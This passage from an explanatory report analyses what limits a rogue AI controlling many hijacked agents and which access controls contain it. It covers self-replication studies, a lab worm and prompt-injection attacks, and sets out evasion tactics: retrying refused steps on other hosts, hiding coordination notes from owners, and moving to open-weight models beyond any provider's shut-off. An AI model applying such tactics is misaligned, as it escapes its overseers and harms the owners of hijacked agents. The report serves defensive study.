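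## What still limits a rogue AI that holds many agents?

If a rogue AI had hijacked hundreds of agents, hijacking more would relax only some of its limits. Each new agent would add permissions, room to read and reason, and another chance at a step that failed elsewhere. But the best model it could reach would be no more skilled than before, and any agent's model might still refuse. Owners could also clean their agents, and the companies that run the models could stop serving them.

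### Can many agents outdo one?

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose a rogue AI is searching 50,000 copied emails for the few that contain passwords. The emails won't fit in one window, but fifty hosts could read 1,000 each and report what they find. A single agent could also work through them in batches, so in this case the extra hosts mainly save time.

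Other work is harder to divide. If a decision depends on details from many documents, one model has to consider them together. The other agents can send it summaries, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters, as the orchestrator in the invoice example left out the read-only condition.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, whose members worked independently, under a coordinator, by exchanging messages, or with both a coordinator and messages. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task.

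The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, and teams of independent agents did 70% worse. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could get more than about 45% of a task right. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

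A rogue AI might lose less from dividing work than the teams Kim and colleagues tested. Each of those teams had the same total budget as a single agent, so every member had less to work with. Each hijacked agent would instead bring extra computing power, paid for by its owner. But the agents would still need to check each other's work. On the study's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results. A rogue AI would therefore have a good reason to put one agent in charge, and defenders would gain more from finding that agent than from finding any of the others.

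Adding agents to an already large team may help little. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed, partly because the agents produced redundant work and lacked diversity. Ten hosts running the same model may well overlook the same thing. If no model within reach can solve a problem, more hosts help only if one of them succeeds by chance and can tell that it has.

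### Retrying a failed step

Extra attempts are more useful when a model can usually do something but not every time. Suppose a plan has six steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and a failure at any step ends the plan. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Now suppose the rogue AI can retry each failed step once on another host that has the same permission. If the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

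0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

One spare host per step would therefore triple the chance of success. But failures often have a common cause. Two hosts may run the same model and refuse the same request, or a bank may block a payment no matter which agent makes it.

Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being impossible for every host, and each attempt at a possible step succeeds eight times in nine. The first attempt then still succeeds 80% of the time overall. With one retry, a step now succeeds about 89% of the time and the whole six-step plan 49%. Even unlimited retries could not raise the plan's chances above 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

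Refusals seem to cluster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to break into test servers. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, refused 62% of the time at the first stage, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. The wording of the task varied between runs, so the stage alone may not explain the difference. Still, a rogue AI that was refused once could expect more refusals from hosts running the same model, unless it changed the request.

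A retry also works only on a host with the right permission. If the firm's only purchasing agent refuses to pay the stranger, fifty mail agents can't make the payment.

### How long stolen access lasts

A rogue AI also loses access as owners cancel keys and clean agents. If it gains credentials at a steady rate, the average number that still work is

usable credentials = credentials gained per day × average life in days.

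If a rogue AI steals ten credentials a day and each lasts seven days, it will have about 70 at a time. If each lasts only an hour, it will have about 0.4 on average (10 × 1/24).

An average of 0.4 working keys means that the rogue AI usually has none. If the thefts came at even intervals, it would get a new key every 2.4 hours, use it for one hour and then wait for the next. A chain that needed two keys at once would rarely be possible. To keep 70 working keys when each lasts an hour, the rogue AI would have to steal 1,680 a day.

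In practice, some stolen credentials last much longer than others. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of model requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked them. An attacker who stole ten credentials a day would hold ten working ones at a time if each lasted 24 hours, and 210 if each lasted about three weeks, as the key stolen from METR did. But even one day can be long enough to do a lot of damage, as the millions of requests suggest.

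The formula also applies to hosts, since each lasts until its owner cleans it or its session ends. In both cases it assumes steady gains and losses. If many hosts depend on the same key, or if a provider finds every copy of the same planted text, the number held can suddenly fall to almost zero.

### Keeping the hosts working together

Many agents do one job and then stop. A rogue AI loses control of such an agent when the session ends, unless it has saved instructions where the next session will read them. A week-long plan would have to survive many such losses, and an agent might finish before passing on an important result.

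The agents' owners also continue to give them orders. Suppose a rogue AI tells a bookkeeper's agent to wait for a confirmation message, but the bookkeeper has asked for a report by noon. The agent may follow the bookkeeper's request or ask the bookkeeper about the other one. In the two-week study of live agents, Ash promised to leave its chat server but abandoned the promise as soon as its owner objected. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents had no owners asking them for something else.

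A rogue AI can coordinate its agents only by sending messages that someone may see. A shared message board is fast but easy to notice. Notes hidden in ordinary email or project files attract less attention, but an agent may take days to read them, and its owner might read them first.

The chance of discovery grows with every host. Suppose each host's owner has a 2% chance of noticing a problem in a given week, independently of the others. With ten hosts, the chance that at least one owner notices that week is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 100 hosts, it is about 87%.

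The rogue AI might lose only one host if the owner finds the strange text, deletes it and tells nobody, but it could lose many more if the owner reports the text and others search for it. Giving every host different instructions would make such a search harder, but would also make the hosts harder to manage.

### What model providers can cut off

A few companies run most of the strongest models, so hundreds of hosts with different owners may depend on the same provider. The provider receives everything its model reads, including the planted instructions. If the provider learned to recognise those instructions, it could block them for all its customers at once, and taking over more hosts that use the same provider would not help the rogue AI.

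Providers already act against some attackers. Help Net Security reports that Google disabled the accounts and other assets of a Chinese-linked espionage group that was using Gemini to design an automated hacking system. In that case the attacker was the customer. When a rogue AI hijacks an agent, the customer is a victim whose other requests are legitimate, so the provider has less reason to suspect the account or close it quickly.

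A provider can't shut off an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that runs on someone else's machine. Some hijacked agents may already run on such models, and a rogue AI might try to set one up for itself.

### A bounded parasite, or a bridge to something else?

People disagree about how much these limits would hold back a rogue AI. On one view, it would still depend on the agents it had compromised. It could do only what their permissions allowed, would think only as well as their models, and would lose everything once owners and providers acted. This view fits eggsyntax's comparison with computer viruses.

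On the other view, a rogue AI needs borrowed access only temporarily. It could use its hosts to get a computer and an open-weight model that it controls, and losing the hosts would then no longer stop it. Air and colleagues warn that once agents replicate outside the systems that launched them, there is "no single off switch".

Crossing the bridge would remove some limits but not others.

| Limit | Do more hosts relax it? | Would a separate machine and open-weight model remove it? |
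|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Yes, if the hosts' grants differ | No |
| Ability of the best model | No | No, and the new model may be weaker |
| Refusals | Partly, through retries | Mostly, because retraining can remove them |
| Owners cleaning hosts | Partly, through spare hosts | Yes, but someone could switch off the new machine |
| Model provider's shut-off | Only if they use another provider | Yes |
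| Detection | No, it becomes more likely | Partly, if the new machine attracts little attention |

A rogue AI without its own weights would also have to change models. It could write down its goals and plans for an open-weight model to follow, but that model might be less skilled and might interpret the goals differently. Whether the new model can continue the work matters more to the victims than whether it counts as the same rogue AI.

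### Palisade's replication tests

Palisade's study tested whether a model can set up such a successor. In each run, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy over a model with its software and instructions, and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Refusals | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
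|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33.3%) | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33.3%) | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (80.6%) | 72.5% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their main figures to measure ability. A rogue AI that depends on its hosts' models would still face refusals, so the last column better reflects its situation.

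The two Qwen models copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model, instead. The GPT and Claude results are therefore more relevant to a rogue AI that runs on other people's agents. Models have quickly become better at setting up other models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in only 6% of its runs.

The tests also show that an attack can fail when agents divide the work. For the Qwen models, one agent broke in and a second was meant to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of those and found the model's files in 12.

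In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. One chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and a stored login that led to full control, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The machines also had expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which models need to run at a useful speed. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines with exploitable flaws is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

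Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes specialists who were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models escaping. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. Copying a large model, such as Qwen3.5-122B with its roughly 119 GB of weights, can also produce suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report put the median time to detect an intrusion at ten days.

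Watkins's point about Mythos seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a rogue AI could use a smaller model. It might not need to break into a machine either, since it could start a suitable one through a hijacked cloud account and download the weights from a public site. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights without anyone suggesting it.

### The Toronto worm

The second study tests whether such copies can keep spreading and share resources. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm at the University of Toronto. It ran on a 2025 open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated imitation of an office network with 33 machines, in which they had planted known weaknesses.

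On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues report the share under its control as 73.8%, apparently because they divided by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified.

The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. In most of these failures, it chose a suitable approach but made errors in the attack code, such as broken syntax. Repeated attempts helped, but failures on the same machine were probably correlated. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts on each machine would have captured about 94% of them. The worm kept returning to difficult machines for a week and still failed to capture about ten.

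Copies of the worm shared stolen credentials, and those on machines without a GPU relied on copies on machines with one to do their reasoning. If defenders cleaned some machines, the remaining copies could continue running and try to retake them. This is the clearest evidence that an AI system can keep acting after losing many hosts.

However, the main runs did not fully test whether the worm could support itself. Guan and colleagues ran all the model's reasoning on a shared pool of their own GPUs so that they could run several experiments at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm also copied itself with tools that the researchers had written, which a rogue AI would have to write or find for itself.

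The network also made spreading easier, because any machine could reach any other. Even so, Guan and colleagues report that the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, far longer than older worms took, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The worm left recognisable traces and made no attempt to hide, a restriction the researchers chose for safety. An attacker might drop that restriction, but hiding would probably take extra work.

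### How small can the new home be?

A rogue AI would be harder to remove if it could run on cheap household devices that nobody monitors. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested parts of this idea at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, these models could match the replication ability of today's larger ones by the end of 2026. The number of copies might take days to double.

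So far, the models that can complete the self-replication process don't fit on the devices they reach. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a model of more than 1 TB, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test finished without GLM-5.2's help.

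Speed is another limit. Fifteen television boxes working together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day, while the $60-a-day agent in the earlier example wrote a million. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a very large network of hijacked devices could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have the combined power of at most about 40 high-end GPUs. Such a network would be hard to shut down but could do little computation.

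Outside experts broadly accept the direction of the forecast. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, expected to start worrying about self-replicating models in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech also expects them, but he objected that Anthropic's test used a trivial way in and that splitting a model across devices isn't quite self-replication.

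### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

In September 2026 Google reported that it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". This supported the view that the laboratory results were still some way from practice, but Google's later findings made the statement out of date within ten weeks.

On 16 November Google described a system it called exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed server. The system compares popular web software before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it, all without a person involved. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system used both leading commercial models and locally hosted ones. A model provider could therefore have cut off only part of the system.

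This weakens the claim that autonomous attacks are beyond current systems, but exploit_agent wasn't a rogue AI. People built it, supplied its model keys and apparently had an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found that such tools currently trade stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

People have already taken the step the bridge view depends on. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese-linked group that ran a local model on hijacked cloud accounts while attacking American medical facilities. This shows that stolen access can be used to host a model outside any provider's control, at least for a while. It doesn't show that an AI would do so unprompted, and Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its evaluations.

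The evidence therefore suggests that a rogue AI would not always be easy to evict, but it gives less support to the idea that the hosts' limits would stop mattering. A rogue AI that moved to a small model would escape its old provider but lose much of its ability. It might avoid some of that loss by running the small model on its own machine and sending hard problems to hosts with stronger models, much as the Toronto worm's copies shared their reasoning. If owners then cleaned all the hosts, the small model would still be running, but it would have to hijack new hosts using only its own skill and any credentials that still worked.

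## Which access controls keep permissions from adding up?

Training can't guarantee that a model will refuse every planted instruction, so owners need controls that still work when it obeys one. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a strict test, which assumes that an attacker chooses everything the model writes and checks that the agent still can't exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it.

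A rogue AI with several hosts could combine their permissions without exceeding any one agent's authority, as in the supplier example. It therefore matters which step in such a chain each control blocks.

### Acting with the requester's rights

An agent can avoid becoming a confused deputy by acting with the rights of whoever is asking. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system in which each request carries a token from the person who started the job, the agent's own identity, and details of the job, such as its time limits. If U is what the user may do, A is what the agent's role allows and C is what the job allows, the agent's access is

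U ∩ A ∩ C,

which contains only the actions that all three permit. An employee who can't open the personnel database then can't reach it through an agent that can.

Limiting an agent to the requesting user's permissions helps less when those permissions are broad. If a stranger's email hijacks an agent working for the finance director, the director's permissions may still allow large payments. An agent that runs on a schedule may have no requesting user.

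Sometimes several people have authority over the same action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, separates "all-of" authority, where a purchase might need approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department, from "any-of" authority, where approval from one of them is enough. It warns against software that silently defaults to any-of, because an agent would then act on incomplete approval. Even an all-of rule fails if a rogue AI can give all three approvals through agents it controls.

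### Authority that only shrinks

With attenuated delegation, an orchestrator can give a sub-agent less authority than it has, but never more. One way to do this is token exchange, in which the orchestrator presents its token to an issuing service, which returns a new one for the sub-agent and records who delegated to whom. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that the token exchange standard fully covers this record but only partly ensures that the sub-agent gets less authority.

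A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without going back to the issuer. The service that accepts it keeps a secret key k and uses a function H that nobody can feasibly run backwards. It computes a first code, and each restriction produces a new one:

s₀ = H(k, token's name)

s₁ = H(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "invoices folder only")

The orchestrator gives the sub-agent the restrictions and the last code, s₂. The sub-agent can add a restriction using only s₂, but to remove "invoices folder only" it would need s₁, which it can't work out. The service recomputes the codes from k and checks that the last one matches the code it receives.

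The orchestrator still has its own wider token, so an attacker gains more by hijacking it than by hijacking a sub-agent. If the orchestrator's model also chooses the sub-agents' restrictions, a hijacked model can leave them out. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a registry outside the agents that limits each sub-agent to the resources for its role, whatever its parent requests.

### Keeping keys from working elsewhere

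A service can require a caller to prove that it is the program or machine the token was issued to, so a copied token fails anywhere else. If Hugging Face's credentials had worked this way in July, the OpenAI agent that took one from the message board would have had to use it through the original server.

A credential broker goes further by keeping the key out of the agent. The agent sends a request to the broker, a separate program that checks the request and uses the key itself, so a hijacked agent has no key to reveal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for private data. The agents handle placeholders, and a trusted program fills in the real values after checking that the agents may output them.

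Neither control stops a rogue AI from making permitted requests through the host, but both limit it to borrowed authority.

### Keeping strangers' text from choosing the action

CaMeL, a 2025 design, tries to stop outside text from changing an agent's plan. Dantuluri and Sundi explain that it derives the plan from the user's request and tags data to restrict how the agent may use it. If the user asks for a summary of the day's invoices, the plan is to read them, summarise them and show the user the result. A request for payment planted in an invoice might distort the summary, but it can't add a payment to the plan.

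This is harder when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, for instance by doing whatever a customer's email asks. If the plan includes paying an invoice, a false account number alone could misdirect the money, unless a rule also forbids paying accounts that appear only in an email.

When agents pass text to one another, its tags have to stay with it. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag through every handover. In the earlier example, the enquiries agent's summary in the project file would still carry a tag showing that the words came from a stranger.

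### Approval that agents can't give

Human approval can break almost any chain if the agents can't give the approval themselves or alter what the person sees. The confirmation email in the supplier example doesn't meet this condition because the mail agent can answer it.

People also get worse at reviewing as requests pile up. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's load, slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed the cap, and planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

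The table shows what each control would do if the rogue AI controlled all three agents in the supplier example.

| Control added | Would it stop the payment to the stranger? |
|---|---|
| Requester's rights | Yes, if the coding agent is working for someone who may not change suppliers |
| Attenuated delegation | Only if some agent never gets a job that includes the permission needed |
| Machine-bound tokens | No, because the AI works through the hosts |
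| Credential broker | No, unless the broker also has a rule against the payment |
| Tracking of outside text | Yes, if the software connects the new entry with the planted text and has a rule against it |
| Human approval | Yes, unless the agents mislead the person |

Narrow, temporary permissions may only slow this chain, because its steps don't have to happen at the same time. The coding agent could add the account on Monday during a job that involves the supplier list, and the purchasing agent could pay it on Friday.

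### A test with a compromised reviewer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checks outside the model can contain an agent that has already gone wrong. In the test system, a Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which gathered information, a Validator, which reviewed the task, and an Executor, which acted. The Supervisor followed a fixed order without using a model. The Researcher and Validator used the same open-weight model, Gemma 4. The Executor could alter a table of 1,000 real email headers, so the table showed whether a harmful action had taken effect.

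Safin and colleagues compared an Executor that accepted the Validator's approval with one that also required a signed token, valid for one use on one task, and checked whether a written policy allowed the action. They ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks with three random seeds each, which gave 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials in each condition.

In the attack called memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and forged every approval. In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the real Validator had to judge the task.

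| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 72 of 72 | 0 of 108 |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0 of 72 | 0 of 108 |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0 of 72 | 64 of 108 (59%) |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0 of 72 | 53 of 108 (49%) |
| Forged approval, with a filter | On | 0 of 72 | 8 of 108 (7%) |

The checks stopped every unsafe action under memory poisoning, even though the Validator remained compromised. But the experiment assumed the compromise and the routine never called a model, so the 72 successes don't show how easily poisoned memory would mislead a real reviewer.

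The forged document caused a different problem. The Validator treated the approval as suspicious and rejected about half of the legitimate tasks, though the rate varied widely between seeds, with a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. The Executor's checks didn't cause these rejections, since they ran only after the Validator had approved a task. Safin and colleagues then added an Observer, an extra call to the same model that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them. This recovered most of the legitimate tasks, but the Validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe ones, which the Executor's checks stopped.

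To find out which check stopped the attacks, the researchers gave the attacker the secret used to sign tokens. The signature alone then gave no protection, because the attacker could sign anything. The policy alone stopped everything both checks had stopped together. In their words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison on only one seed and didn't test an attacker without the secret, against whom the signature might have helped.

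The policy in the main tests copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it couldn't be wrong. The researchers also wrote a separate list of permitted actions without using the labels, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. That is better evidence, but the same group wrote the list and the tasks. A firm would have to write its policy without knowing which requests will turn out to be harmful. The study also used only one model and one arrangement of agents, and the forged approval it tested was easy to spot.

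The results provide little evidence about permission chaining, because this policy checks each action separately. In the supplier example, each step towards paying the stranger would pass, because each agent uses only a permission it needs for its ordinary work.

### Rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' framework, SEAgent, goes beyond checking single actions by tracking how information flows between agents, tools and databases, each of which gets a label in advance. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces fixed rules whatever an agent decides. Depending on the rules, SEAgent allows a particular path, blocks it or asks the user.

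In one test scenario, guests may leave messages for a smart-home agent but may not open the front door. The owner asks the agent to read the messages, and a guest's message contains an instruction to open the door. This attack often worked on a model trained to resist injections. A path rule could block the door tool once a guest's message had influenced the agent.

The SEAgent framework covers malicious text from a user, a tool's output or a stored document, as well as instructions from another agent and unauthorised actions by an untrusted one. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against it on the benchmarks they used. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that used several tools.

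In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the goal completion rate by up to 10.7% and cut the text the models processed by more than 38%, with no real loss of speed. Security measures don't usually improve performance, but SEAgent also selects which past context each agent receives, which may explain the gain.

A perfect score on a benchmark doesn't rule out a path that nobody thought to forbid. Ji and colleagues also assume that all tools come from a trusted source, which excludes the poisoned tools that Ox Security found. A path rule could still address the supplier example, for instance by requiring a person's approval when one agent adds a supplier and another confirms it. SEAgent would need to monitor both agents, and it might miss the connection if the supplier list were in ordinary software that it doesn't monitor.

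### Gaps in the standards

Firms could build many of these controls from existing parts. Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for secure delegation between agents, including authority that shrinks as it is delegated, machine-bound and short-lived credentials, quick revocation, a complete audit trail, and enforcement outside the model. They compared nine existing standards with the list.

By their assessment, no standard fully meets more than three of the eight, and none fully provides a complete audit trail or revocation that spreads promptly. The tokens that best handle shrinking authority are weaker at binding to a machine, and the standards for machine identity don't shrink authority. No standard profile combines these features for handovers between agents.

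Dantuluri and Sundi also examined the default settings of four widely used tools for building agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements, while the authorisation rules of the MCP tool protocol met some of them partly. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add one. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph, with a script in place of a model, and assessed the others by inspecting code or reading the specification. Their two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and auditing, so the individual ratings need checking.

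They then built a broker of about 160 lines of code. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could take all 8,100. With the broker, it could take exactly the actions its task required, 1.5 on average. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, though random forgeries are a weak test of a sound signature. A stolen token worked if the thief could also pose as the right machine.

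Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these principles, and they haven't yet tested the broker with a live model. Their claim to block confused deputies also needs qualifying because, as with capabilities, a hijacked agent can still misuse a permission that its task requires. They measured only one compromised sub-agent at a time, not what several could do together.

### Checking the total

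Reviewing permissions one by one can miss an agent that has no access itself but can approve access for others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) calls this gatekeeping. The mail agent in the supplier example is a similar gatekeeper, since it can't pay anyone but can confirm who gets onto the list.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that a system must be able to set and enforce limits on combined access. After a violation, the system should also identify everything that later agents derived from the improper access. The paper sets out these requirements but doesn't propose a design. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a design that uses a live graph of users, agents, sessions and delegations. A firm could query the graph to find which agents can currently open a particular patient's records. The graph could also supply the grants needed to calculate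 combined access, but someone would still have to add the rules that connect those grants.

Another approach is to withdraw permissions as an agent becomes less trustworthy. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, score agents on several kinds of reliability, using repeated checks and counting failures more heavily than successes. If an agent passes a check with probability ρ and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score for that kind of reliability settles at

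T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13. The system combines the scores so that a single low one can remove an agent's risky permissions even if the agent seems cooperative. Nipu and colleagues support this with proofs and simulations but did not test it on live agents. The system also depends on the checks detecting a problem, and a hijacked mail agent that answers one extra confirmation request might pass them all.

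Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined access as one of the two main unsolved problems in their review, alongside enforcement at the moment an agent acts.

### When the hosts have different owners

The live graph in *Overlaying Governance* depends on one trusted centre that every agent can reach, but a rogue AI's hosts may belong to firms that share no such centre.

Suppose a rogue AI has compromised two agents. One belongs to a parts supplier and is allowed to send customers the supplier's new bank details. The other belongs to a manufacturer and is allowed to confirm such changes before the manufacturer's software pays the next bill. The rogue AI makes the first agent send false details and the second confirm them. Each firm's log records an authorised agent doing its ordinary job. To work out what the two agents can do together, someone would need both firms' lists of permissions,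 which neither firm has a reason to share with the other.

In a study for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues distinguish organisations that have agreed on common rules from agents that meet on the open internet. For the first group, they propose a shared identity system that links each agent to an accountable owner, and signed logs that investigators can combine. They also propose requiring members to report incidents, monitoring patterns across all the agents, and adding a clearance period before a deal takes effect so that people have time to intervene.

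A hijacked agent would pass the identity check because it does belong to the supplier. The joined logs could show what happened, but probably only after the payment. The clearance period looks more useful, if the notice goes to a person whose messages the agents can't answer.

Nobody has the authority to make every agent on the open internet carry an identity. The technical standards exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues agent credentials. They point to Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates free and automatic, as a possible model.

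### Shared revocation and detection by providers

A firm that finds one of its agents hijacked can revoke the agent's permissions, but other firms may not hear of it in time. Reid and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before committing would have prevented this.

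With a shared revocation service, the parts supplier could warn every customer at once to ignore its agent. But without a central provider in contact with everyone who accepts a credential, no one can reliably tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems rely on short expiry times, which work poorly for agents that run for months. A shared service would also need to verify the reports it receives, or an attacker could use it to shut out healthy agents. As in the ConnectWise case, it wouldn't remove credentials that an intruder had already added elsewhere.

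A model provider that serves both the supplier and the manufacturer could warn them when it recognises planted instructions. But it would see text rather than permissions, so it might not notice that the two requests together redirect a payment.

### Privacy, cost and usability

Monitoring across firms would collect information that the firms have good reasons to keep separate, such as prices, customer names and security failures. The pooled log would also be an attractive target for attackers. Agents already leak some of this information in ordinary work. Reid and colleagues cite studies in which agents told to keep something private revealed it anyway, for instance while explaining a decision.

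No single operator can halt a failure that spreads through several platforms, and Reid and colleagues consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its emergency stop interrupted other parties' business. They also warn that monitoring agents' messages may lead agents to communicate in ways that monitors can't read.

Access checks add little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second for each decision, while a model's reply takes a large fraction of a second or longer. Most of the expense comes from running the broker and the identity system behind it. Narrow permissions can also remove the reason for having an agent. Reid and colleagues observe that firms often restrict an agent's actions so tightly that an ordinary risk assessment can cover them all, which suits routine procedures but rules out a general-purpose assistant.

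### How widely are these controls in use?

There is little independent evidence, and most of it comes from examining software rather than asking firms what they do. Surapani and colleagues excluded vendor marketing from their review and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, limit it to what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

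The best measurement covers MCP servers, which supply agents with tools. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Some of those tools, such as a public weather lookup, may be harmless. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

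Payments are further ahead, perhaps because banks already had shared rules and a way to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for cardholders at two banks. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. But they see only the payment, not what else the agent is allowed to do or which other agents influenced it.
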